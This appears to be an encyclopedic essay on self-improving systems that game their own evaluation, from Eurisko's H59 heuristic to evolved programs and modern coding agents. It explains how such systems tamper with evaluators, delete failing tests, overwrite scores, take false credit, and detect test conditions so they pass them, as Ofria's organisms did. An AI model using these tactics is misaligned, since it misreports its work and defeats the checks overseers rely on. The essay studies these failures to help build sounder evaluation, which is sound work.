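# Self-improving systems that game their own evaluation, from Eurisko to modern coding agents

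## How a self-improving system is scored, and how a score can rise without improvement

A self-improving system is a program that proposes changes to itself, or to the rules it follows, and keeps the changes that score well. Eurisko, the discovery program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, revised its own rules of thumb this way. Most modern counterparts combine a large language model (a program trained on text that can write both prose and code) with an agent harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Some retrain the model and others rewrite the harness. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) count only durable changes to the model's parameters or its harness as self-improvement, which excludes the notes and plans that an agent discards when a task ends.

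In all these systems, an evaluator turns the behaviour of each candidate version into a measured score, which decides which version survives. The evaluator may be code, a set of tests, another model or a person. The designers want to improve the true objective, but they usually cannot compute it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which the real quality of a self-improving system's successor is how much better it is at producing its own successor, and this takes a long time to find out. The measured score is therefore used as a substitute, and it can rise without any improvement in the true objective.

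### The loop, and a program that sorts

The loop has four steps. The system proposes a change, the evaluator scores it, a selection rule keeps or rejects it, and the next round starts from whatever was kept. Published accounts divide the loop slightly differently. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a diagnosis of what needs improving and includes selection in evaluation, while *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) lists proposing, running, evaluating and retaining. Selection is a separate step here because it can fail even when the evaluator works correctly.

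A hypothetical program sorts lists of numbers and can edit its own sorting routine. Its evaluator consists of ten test lists and a checker. In each round, the program writes four altered routines, the evaluator counts how many of the ten lists each one sorts correctly, and the program adopts the highest-scoring one if it beats the current routine. The edits come from a few editing rules. A ledger records which rule proposed each adopted change, and the program uses rules with a good record more often. The true objective is a routine that sorts any list.

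A system games its evaluation when its measured score rises without a matching gain on the true objective. Like most of the literature, this definition leaves out intent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and Wang and colleagues require that an auditor be able to classify a bad edit from the code before and after it, whatever the model was aiming at. The definition also has to cover systems without aims, such as the editing rules of the sorting program. Selection can still produce gaming there, because if one random edit in a thousand happens to break the checker, the loop keeps that edit for its score of ten. Gaming is also a matter of degree, since one change can produce both a real gain and a false one.

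### Five false rises

The ledger is easy to overlook because its entries do not look like scores. Suppose one editing rule writes its own name beside changes that other rules proposed. Its rating rises and it gets more turns, but the sorting routine is no better. The ten test results are still correct, so somebody watching only the tests would notice nothing wrong. Eurisko's best-known failure was of this kind. Wang and colleagues list seven obligations that an edit to a harness can break, and one is correct attribution, which means that an item belongs to the producer, version and run named in its record.

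A more familiar way to raise the score is to alter the evaluator. If the system deletes the three lists on which the routine fails, seven out of ten becomes seven out of seven. It can also replace the checker with a line that always returns "correct", or swap the test lists for lists already in order. An edit can also change the result after the tests have run. In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, two lines inside an otherwise harmless change overwrite the accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. All of these are evaluator tampering, which covers changes to the evaluator, its inputs or its records, including the false ledger entry. Rerunning the original evaluator from a copy that the system could not reach exposes a false test result. Detecting a false ledger entry requires comparing the ledger with the history of who changed what.

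Neither check helps when the evaluator is intact but wrong. For example, a checker might confirm that the output is in ascending order and has the right length, but not that it contains the numbers that went in. A routine that returns a row of zeros would then pass all ten tests. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical study of programs that learn from a reward signal, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) reserve the word "gaming" for such cases and distinguish them from tampering with the reward function or with the information it receives. In wider use the word covers both, but the distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. Locking the file stops tampering, but the routine that returns zeros would still pass. Evaluators that are language models have less clear-cut flaws. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case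 in which the judging model gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser arrived at a prompt that wrapped every answer in boilerplate full of them.

Even if the checker is repaired to test everything it should, a program that can read the ten lists can produce a routine that stores them with their correct answers. That routine scores ten and fails on an eleventh list. Subtler versions are harder to spot. For example, if all ten lists are short, a routine that fails on long ones still scores ten. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) notes that language models with access to unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of code) may delete a failing check or write a special case for it instead of fixing the fault. Access to the tests therefore allows both tampering (deleting the check) and fitting to visible tests (writing the special case).

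The fifth false rise is luck, and it needs no access and no flaw. Suppose the present routine and all four rewrites each sort 70 per cent of lists correctly, with independent failures, so that none is better than another. On ten lists drawn at random each passes seven on average, but the best of the four passes about 8.4. The loop will often adopt the lucky one and log an improvement. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general size of the effect. For the best-scoring of *K* candidates on fresh tests, the measured gain exceeds the true gain on average by

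$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

where *s* is the spread of true quality among the candidates, *e* is the random error in each candidate's score apart from any error they all share, and κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for sixteen). The formula assumes normally distributed effects and errors. In the sorting example *s* is zero and *e* is about 1.45 tests, which gives an overstatement of 1.5 tests, close to the exact 1.4. More candidates make it worse. More tests shrink *e*, and real differences between candidates help too, because the winner is then more likely to deserve its place.

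Hu and Tang also measured the effect in running loops. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks, and the researchers scored the results on 600 held-out items that were never available to the model or the selection rule. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items in the selection set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On a set of banking queries, the score in the 16-item loops rose 12.5 points while held-out accuracy did not detectably change. But on a question-classification task, loops with the same small selection set made a real gain of about 14 points, so an inflated score does not prove that nothing improved. The study was pre-registered and had eight runs per setting, which makes it better evidence than most in this area, but it covers only edits to instructions and no coding agents.

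A held-out test exposes gains that came from luck or from fitting to the tests, but scores alone can't distinguish the two. That requires finding out whether information about the tests reached the system.

### Breaking a limit

Suppose the sorting program is allowed ten seconds per run and changes the limit to a hundred. If its routine already finished in two seconds, the score doesn't change. If the routine was correct but too slow, the score rises. The routine does sort the lists, but it takes longer than the designers allowed. Whether this is gaming depends on whether speed was part of the true objective. The program breached the limit either way, so it is best to record the breach as a separate act. Akhbari makes the same distinction, placing the budget in the problem statement and the evaluator in the system that tackles the problem.

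Extra computation can also make a program look as if it has a better method of improving itself, even when it breaks no rules, because more attempts raise the chance of finding one strong candidate. Pu and colleagues point out that the resulting routine may be a real advance, but that this does not show that the *improver* got better.

### What the system can do to its evaluator

How a system's score can rise without improvement depends largely on whether the system can edit its evaluator, can only see it, acts as its own evaluator, or does none of these.

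A system that can edit its evaluator can raise its score by any route, and blocking one route leaves the others open. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, built a benchmark in which an agent trains machine-learning models inside a folder that also holds the scoring code and the test data. They ran scripted attacks under four sets of permissions, with 120 runs per set for each of two language models. When they scored with a protected copy of the evaluator, the attack that read the test data during training still succeeded every time. When they blocked access to the test data but left the evaluator editable, tampering with the evaluator succeeded every time. Only the two defences together stopped both attacks. Because the researchers scripted the attacks, the results show what each defence prevents but not how often an agent would attempt them.

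A system that can see its evaluator can fit its output to it and find its flaws more easily. Systems can also see the evaluator in ways designers don't expect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports early runs in which agents with file access worked in folders that still contained the outputs of earlier evaluations, and one agent's recorded reasoning cited the expected answer. The acceptance rule can be exposed as well as the tests. *Can a search hold its own bar?* argues, from a derivation rather than observed behaviour, that a search can optimise against the rule once it is part of the searching program's environment.

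A system that evaluates itself can get a high score for wrong output without editing the evaluator or seeing the answers. If the sorting routine and its checker both compare numbers as text, the routine puts 10 before 9 and the checker passes it. Testing more lists would not reveal the error, because the checker shares it. Pu and colleagues cite work in which one model component sets tasks and another solves them, and the two increasingly agree on incorrect answers. Self-judged improvement is the general term for arrangements in which a system judges its own work, can edit its evaluator, or shares its evaluator's errors.

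The remaining case is a system with no access to its evaluator. Its verdicts come from a ground-truth anchor, a source that it cannot change or influence, such as a proof checker or a set of hidden answers labelled by people. The system cannot tamper with this source, but it can still benefit from luck or from flaws in the evaluation. For example, a blind search can stumble on the row of zeros without having read any of the checker's code. Hidden tests also become less reliable with use, because each score returned to the system reveals a little about them. There are formal results on how far any measured score can stand in for a true objective.

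### When the false gain is inherited

If the sorting program returns zeros for one user's list, the damage ends with that job, but if it adopts the routine that returns zeros, every later version starts from that routine. Adopting a change to the checker is worse, because every candidate then scores ten, whether it is good or bad. The program never changes again if it accepts only higher scores, and if it also accepts ties, it adopts harmful edits as easily as useful ones.

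*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes one-time exploits of a scorer from those that persist. Picking the best of several answers can exploit a scorer once, without any learning. Exploits can accumulate when they are carried forward by retraining, a revised prompt, or an entry in shared memory.

There is some evidence that this happens along real lineages, the chains of versions from a starting system to a given descendant. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agents in published records of self-improving systems. In the two systems that ran for 80 to 100 rounds, edits that a language-model auditor flagged as tampering in the first ten rounds were still active in final agents. On a test set with planted examples, the auditor found about 75 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the harmless control edits. The real edits have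 no verified labels, so the evidence that tampering persists is stronger than the evidence for the exact count.

Fixing the evaluator may not fix later versions of the system. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated benchmark tasks led a self-modifying agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code for unrelated, harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

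## Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries, 1976 to 1984

Eurisko began as an attempt to fix an earlier program that had stopped making progress. That program was AM, the Automated Mathematician, the subject of Douglas Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford University. It produced new ideas by altering and combining ideas from set theory. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that quotes Lenat at length, reports that AM started with 115 concepts and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. It arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

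Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets gave poor guidance about numbers, and that AM had no way to write better ones. He therefore wanted a program that could treat heuristics as another subject to explore. *EURISKO* (1983), his main paper on the program, reports that the obvious version of this idea failed for years. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some of which ran to more than a page of Lisp code, and changing blocks that large almost always produced useless rules. Results improved once he split the heuristics into many small labelled pieces, averaging three lines instead of sixty.

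### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko stored everything it had information about as a unit, a record with named slots. Mathematical operations, users, weapons in a game and heuristics all had units. Lenat's example is the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a game of space battles. Its Worth slot rated how useful such guns were to a ship, and its MyWorth slot rated how useful the unit itself had been to the program. The prefix "My" marked facts about the record rather than the thing it described. Both ratings ran from 0 to 1000 and started at 500. MyWorth fell to 400 after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little. Worth fell to 100 over many simulated battles, because ships could buy enough armour to make the guns harmless. Another slot, MyCreator, named the unit's creator, either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that produced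 it.

A heuristic's rating stood in for the true objective, which was to find rules that led to good discoveries. Lenat lists some factors in a unit's usefulness to the program: how compact it was, how little computer time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies Eurisko had built with it, and how many changes to it had proved fruitful. The list ends in "etc.", and he gives no formula.

The rating affected what the program did next. Eurisko ran three nested loops. In the outermost, it selected a topic, such as number theory or games, and worked on it for minutes or occasionally days of computing time. Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them. Eurisko took the top task, checked whether its reasons still held, and collected the heuristics that might help with it. In the innermost loop, it ran those heuristics until the time allowance was used up. Other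 things being equal, it chose heuristics that were more specific, faster, or higher in Worth. It then recorded the time and memory used and any new units.

Because heuristics were units, other heuristics could generalise them, specialise them or lower their ratings. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the example of R26, a useful heuristic that took a great deal of computing time. When R26 was applied to itself, it produced a variant that also required plenty of time to be available. The variant's Worth rose while the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

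The scoring could also catch a bad change. Because a heuristic called H12 had a good record, another heuristic proposed generalising it, and a third did so by replacing AND with OR in the quick test of whether H12 might be relevant to a task. The altered version passed that test much more often, but it passed the stricter test that followed no more often than before, and the quick test was no faster. Comparing the two tests exposed the mistake. Eurisko deleted the altered version and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented it, including one that forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed until that heuristic had a record.

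Eurisko's heuristics could also modify its own code. About half of the program's functions had units, as did 200 common functions of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp in which Lenat wrote it. Eurisko found that a fast equality test could often replace a slower, more thorough one, and went through its code making the substitution. Most such changes were "downright bugs", Lenat writes, but an occasional one was an improvement. He had also stored the control loops as units so that the program could improve them, but every attempt resulted in bugs.

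### H59 signs other rules' work

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were somewhat excited but could not at first understand what it was doing so well. By watching it run, they eventually found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was the same kind of tampering as the sorting program's false ledger entry. H59 changed only the record of where the conjectures had come from, leaving the conjectures and their ratings as they were.

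How credit turned into Worth is undocumented in Lenat's paper, so the following calculation is a toy with invented numbers. Eight heuristics start with a Worth of 500. Each time a heuristic's name appears on a valued conjecture, its Worth rises by a fifth of the distance that remains to 1000, which means that after *n* credits it stands at

$$W_n = 1000 - 500 \times 0.8^{\,n}$$

In every round, seven of the heuristics produce one valued conjecture each. The eighth produces nothing, but signs all seven.

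| Round | Credits of each productive heuristic | Its Worth | Credits of the signing heuristic | Its Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 600 | 7 | 895 |
| 2 | 2 | 680 | 14 | 978 |
| 3 | 3 | 744 | 21 | 995 |
| 4 | 4 | 795 | 28 | 999 |

Splitting the credit between the names on a conjecture does not fix this. If two names each earn half the usual step, the signing heuristic still reaches 974 after four rounds, while the heuristics that made the discoveries reach only 672. The signing heuristic earns more than any of the others because it shares the credit for all of their discoveries. It would rise even faster if they were more productive, and would earn nothing if the program discovered nothing.

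In the real program, a false rating would have put H59 ahead of better heuristics whenever other considerations were equal, and H59 would have used up some of the time available for a task. Eurisko also had a heuristic that recommended generalising any operator with a long record of success, and this recommendation had produced the bad variant of H12. H59's falsified record would have made it an obvious candidate for generalisation, so the program might have spent its effort on producing more heuristics like it. Lenat does not report any descendants of H59, but he writes that this "generic type of finessing" was particularly difficult to prevent, which may mean that he met it more than once.

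A person noticed the problem because 999 was such a remarkable number. He might have missed a more modest cheat. In the toy calculation, a heuristic that put its name on only one conjecture per round would finish with 795, the same score as the seven heuristics that had earned it.

### Why the safeguard had to sit outside

A natural fix would be to check each name before accepting it. Eurisko had some of the information needed, because the creation record of a machine-made unit pointed to the task during which the unit was created. The program could have compared the names on a conjecture with the heuristics that had run in that task.

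But the check would have been code inside Eurisko, and the heuristics had full access to that code, so Lenat concluded that they would also have access to any safeguard he added. A heuristic that happened to disable the check, or to alter the task records it relied on, could then collect false credit and rise as H59 had. Lenat does not describe a heuristic that actually disabled a safeguard.

His solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify, similar to the fixed outer loop in some later coding agents. This was a concession, because elsewhere in the same paper he argues against separating rules about rules from ordinary rules, and for storing the control structure where the program can change it. He probably lost little in practice, because Eurisko's changes to its control code had never worked.

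The contents of the protected code are not recorded, and whether it could stop H59 depends on them. Protecting only the routine that calculated Worth would not have been enough, since that routine could run correctly on a false list of names. The protected code also had to control write access to the list, or compare the list with a history that the heuristics could not edit. Lenat does not report how well the protection worked afterwards.

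### The heuristic that condemned itself

After H59, Lenat describes a second bug, which he considered stranger. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. Since this heuristic was also machine-made, it applied to itself, and Eurisko happened to pick it as one of the first to eliminate, which fixed the bug.

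This case shows how much damage one bad rule could do in a program whose rules could delete each other, but it isn't gaming, because no score rose falsely. Eurisko escaped largely by luck. If there had been twenty machine-made heuristics and Eurisko had deleted them in random order, on average nine or ten others would have gone before the bad one. The protected code would not necessarily have helped, because Eurisko needed some way to delete heuristics that were worth deleting.

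Johnson mentions a third kind of fault, mutant heuristics that did little except trigger themselves again, trapping the program in an endless loop. Lenat had partly prepared for this by having Eurisko keep statistics on how long each function normally took, so it could detect that it might be stuck.

### Loopholes that Lenat wanted: the Traveller fleets

Eurisko's public success came from exploiting the rules of a war game, and nobody on Lenat's side regarded this as a failure. In the game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and each ship required about fifty design decisions. Battles involved little tactical skill, so the quality of the design usually decided the result.

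Lenat entered the rules by hand as 146 units and gave the program a respectable starting fleet of about twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle against a rival design, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It used these differences to propose several candidate design rules. It tested them against recorded battles, and if more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one candidate and broke the others. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the design rules involved at a somewhat lower worth and tried something very different.

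Eurisko's fleet in the July 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Nearly all the other entrants brought about twenty large, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. According to Lenat, Eurisko's side typically lost 15 ships and the enemy 5 in the first exchange of fire, but a few exchanges later the enemy had none left and Eurisko still had dozens. Several opponents resigned early, one before firing a shot. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

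Some of Eurisko's ship designs exploited details that the game's designers had not thought through. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight on unimpaired, whereas a starting crew of 100 would have fallen to 10.

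Another loophole involved a tiny, unarmed and very agile ship that almost nothing could hit. The idea came from a simulation in which a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, it could leave this ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and start the battle again as many times as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

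The organisers changed the rules for 1982, including a ban on repairs during battle. Lenat thought the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole favoured a ship that, once damaged, fired on itself and sank to avoid slowing the fleet. Most of the 1982 fleet was fast and had no armour, the opposite of the year before, and Lenat won again. Eurisko had kept some general lessons from the first year, including a heuristic that favoured designs that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. Johnson reports that the organisers then asked Lenat not to come back and told him they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won in 1983.

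Whether any of this counts as gaming depends on whose objective is used. Lenat states that his goal was to win the tournament, not to learn about real warfare, so for him the measured score and the true objective were almost the same. The game's designers wanted rules under which plausible fleets did well. By that standard, the crew of 101 exploited a flaw in an evaluator that had not been tampered with.

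Unlike H59, the fleets were also tested outside Eurisko. A mistake in Lenat's simulation could have produced designs that won only inside the program, but other people ran the tournament and supplied the opposing fleets. Although the evidence is limited to two events of six rounds each, with several early resignations, the wins did not depend on a score that Eurisko had given itself.

### Lenat's share of the work

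By the time of the 1983 paper, Eurisko had used 1300 hours of processor time on Xerox 1100 workstations for the Traveller fleets. Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000, which would average just under eight minutes each and fits Lenat's range of two to thirty minutes. After every twelve hours or so of running, Lenat reviewed the results, removing heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. At that rate, he did around a hundred reviews.

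Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. In his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the value of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time. The split is his own impression. He does not report letting the program run without his help, or doing the same work without the program.

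It is hard to judge how well Eurisko's own scoring worked, because a person was part of the evaluator in the Traveller runs and read the heuristics as well as their ratings. He may have removed some rules with undeserved ratings in a morning's culling, before anybody understood why they had scored so well. The successes are therefore little evidence of how well the Worth numbers would have worked unsupervised, and H59 suggests that they could go badly wrong.

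### One paragraph of evidence

Nearly everything known about H59 comes from a single paragraph in Lenat's paper. He doesn't include the heuristic's code or a log of the run, and he gives no figure for how often such rules appeared. He also wrote the program, ran it and judged its results himself. But the story is specific, it doesn't make him look especially good, and the mechanism fits what he documents elsewhere about creator records and editable code. It is good evidence that Eurisko could fail in this way, though we can learn little from it about how often that happened.

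Later accounts add less evidence than they seem to. Johnson describes a heuristic that searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. In Lenat's version, it acted when a new conjecture appeared and added its name to those of the other discoverers. Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so both accounts probably come from Lenat and describe the same episode. In a later encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the heuristic listed itself as the creator of other useful *heuristics*, and the program used it more often as a result. The increased use is likely, given how Eurisko chose its rules, but Lenat's paragraph does not mention it.

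In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) concluded that discovering new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected and that the way a program represents its concepts is crucial to its success. Lenat had already given an example in the 1983 paper. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp, and because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics, a small change to the code often gave another meaningful concept. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a more general concept that is still worth studying. This made AM's success seem to Lenat "much more like a fluke".

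If this explanation is right, a heuristic can get too much credit without any tampering. Where almost any small edit produces something useful, even a mediocre heuristic will build up a good record. That record will be accurate but misleading, because much of the credit belongs to the representation. The same heuristic can then fail in a domain where useful edits are rare, as AM's heuristics did when its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page.

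Other researchers disagreed about how much had been learned. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for the novel behaviour it had shown but a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that AM's promise had not been borne out, but also that Lenat's effort to explain its problems was unusual in a field that tended to drop projects after a handful of examples. Lenat's explanations are good, but for H59 he reports no experiment, such as a comparison of runs with and without the protected code.

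For four decades outsiders could not do that experiment either, because Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself. The code came to light in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer who writes as White_Flame describes searching the web for file names mentioned in the AM thesis and finding Lenat's old files in SAILDART, a public archive of computer files from Stanford. The files had been password-protected while Lenat was alive. In 2024 another programmer got Eurisko running on Medley, a modern version of Interlisp, "with almost no changes". *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for compiling and starting it.

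The recovery establishes that Eurisko existed as a working program. Anyone who reads Lisp can look for the code that adjusted Worth, which would replace the invented formula above with the real one. The recovery does not confirm the story of H59. Neither White_Flame's page nor the running instructions mention the heuristic, and since Eurisko wrote H59 during a run, there is no reason to expect it among the files that Lenat typed in. It could survive in a saved copy of the program's units from the right period. The recovered version may also date from before or after the protected code was introduced, which would affect what a new run could produce.

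A single rerun that produced no heuristic like H59 would prove little, because the program's path depended on random mutations, the units it started with, and what Lenat removed in the mornings. A long series of runs would be more informative. If heuristics that took credit for other rules' discoveries appeared repeatedly, that would support Lenat's account and show how often they arise, which his paper does not report.

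## Evolved programs that exploited their tests, and designs that demanded proof, 1990s to 2010s

Eurisko's mutations followed heuristics, many written by a person. Digital evolution works with much less guidance. It copies programs or simulated bodies, alters the copies at random, and lets some of them reproduce. In engineering work, a measured score called a fitness function determines which ones. Nothing in such a system models its evaluator or plans around it, yet researchers have repeatedly found high scores that did not reflect any improvement.

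Like self-improving systems, these systems propose changes, score them and keep the ones that score well, and false gains arise in that loop. Most of them are not fully self-improving, because the procedure that makes and selects the changes stays fixed.

### Organisms that stopped reproducing under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected accounts from the researchers who ran the experiments. One came from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, whose organisms were small programs that copied themselves. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so reproduced faster. Ofria was studying adaptation to high mutation rates. At such rates, according to a Caltech account of research on this question, a slow replicator that tolerates mutations can beat a faster one that does not.

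To study tolerance by itself, he wanted to stop the organisms from getting faster. His system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Survival therefore depended on a low score in the test environment, while the true objective was a population that never sped up.

Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that he was giving every organism the same inputs in the test environment. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. They passed the test because they seemed not to reproduce, then reproduced quickly in the main population, where the inputs varied. Random mutation sometimes makes copying depend on an input, and here such a mutation could let a faster-reproducing organism pass the test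 without any understanding of it.

Ofria's first patch drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. That helped, but rates continued to rise. The organisms now used the random inputs like a coin toss, performing the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test.

An even chance of passing the test was enough, probably because the system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred. Exact copies of a fast organism that had passed were not tested again, and its mutated offspring only had to reproduce no faster than their already fast parent. The fix that finally worked tracked reproduction rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

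### Bodies that drew energy from the simulator

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks controlling the joints. When he bred them for swimming, some twitched small body parts very fast and swam at unrealistic speeds. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats velocity and force as constant during each short time step. The resulting errors can grow quickly when movements are fast.

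A weight on a spring shows the effect. If it swings with angular frequency *ω* and the simulator uses time steps of length *h*, each step changes its energy from *E* to

$$E' = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E$$

although the energy of a real frictionless spring would stay the same. At a hundred steps per second, a weight swinging at 1 radian per second gains about 1 per cent in a simulated second. At 10 radians per second it gains about 170 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why selection for speed would favour twitching. Sims fixed this and a similar bug in the handling of collisions, and the creatures went on to evolve ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

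The length of the time step caused a different problem for Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft robots built from cells and selected them for locomotion. To save computation, their simulator took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the longer steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells out, which made the robots vibrate and drift rapidly across the ground.

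The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size, and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Each robot's body had determined how accurately the simulator scored it, even though the robots had not altered the simulator's code.

### Repairs that emptied the program

GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, evolves repairs for bugs in other people's programs. Its fitness function is the number of tests the altered program passes. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer 2013), a keynote talk, describes several early results that passed every test. One involved a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server. Five tests covered ordinary requests, such as requests for pages, and one test exposed the hole. GenProg removed POST handling.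 When the researchers added a test that required POST handling to work, GenProg produced a good repair.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. This is a real example of the problem illustrated by the hypothetical routine that returned a row of zeros, and adding more tests led to a better repair here too.

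In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of trusted output. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the trusted files when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the test code gave a perfect score to that candidate and to all the others. This was evaluator tampering, and it shows a danger of letting candidates share an evaluator, because one candidate's tampering made every later comparison meaningless. The researchers discovered the deletion by reading the winning programs.

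Some exploits depended on mismatches between two pieces of test code. The test program for the programming language PHP and the wrapper that GenProg used interpreted a status number differently, so when GenProg produced a repair that made PHP crash every time, the wrapper recorded a pass. In another case, the evaluator limited processor time to catch endless loops, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used almost no processor time.

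The researchers generally dealt with such cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. Weimer also suggested checking, before using a test, whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. This check would have caught the empty list, but not the web server without POST, most of whose functions still worked.

### From anecdotes to a count

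We can't tell from these stories how often gaming occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising results on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand, so they are good evidence that each kind of failure can happen, but nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred.

GenProg's developers reported that their program repair system had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 defects reported as fixed, no reported patch gave the right output even on the tests used to accept it. The acceptance scripts were at fault, because some checked only that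 the program had exited without reporting an error.

Of the 110 patches that did give the right output on every test, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. The researchers therefore built Kali, a simpler system that can only remove functionality, and hypothesized that it would be at least as effective as GenProg. Kali produced patches that passed all the tests for 27 defects, against GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3, against GenProg's 2. The low number of correct repairs was partly due to the benchmark, because 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to the software rather than bugs. Even so, GenProg correctly repaired only about 3 per cent of the remaining 69.

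When Qi and colleagues repeated the runs that had produced incorrect patches, using corrected scripts and tests that exposed each bad patch, GenProg produced no patches at all. They suggest that GenProg may have been unable to express the right repairs. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg's own search space contained only 3 of those patches. They also suggest that the score gave the search little guidance. Usually only one test failed at the start, so a half-finished repair scored no better than the original program. In Weimer's small examples, an extra test had led to a real repair in place of a false one, but on these larger programs stronger tests only removed the false repairs.

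GenProg's developers have since defended some deletions. In a trial on a web server, one repair closed a security hole in PHP by disabling part of a text-replacement function. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, report that the share of past PHP requests whose answers changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. That repair may be an improvement if the true objective is to keep an unattended server safe overnight, which is a reasonable point about emergencies but doesn't make the patches correct. The developers also accept that tests specify only part of what a program should do, so some program can always pass them and still be wrong.

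### A machine that must prove its changes

A program can judge a change to itself by proof instead of by a sample of tests. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Schmidhuber contrasted this design with earlier learners that judged changes by results, and complained that Lenat's program had also needed human help.

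The machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver that acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs. Its goal is a utility function, typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\!\left[\,\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

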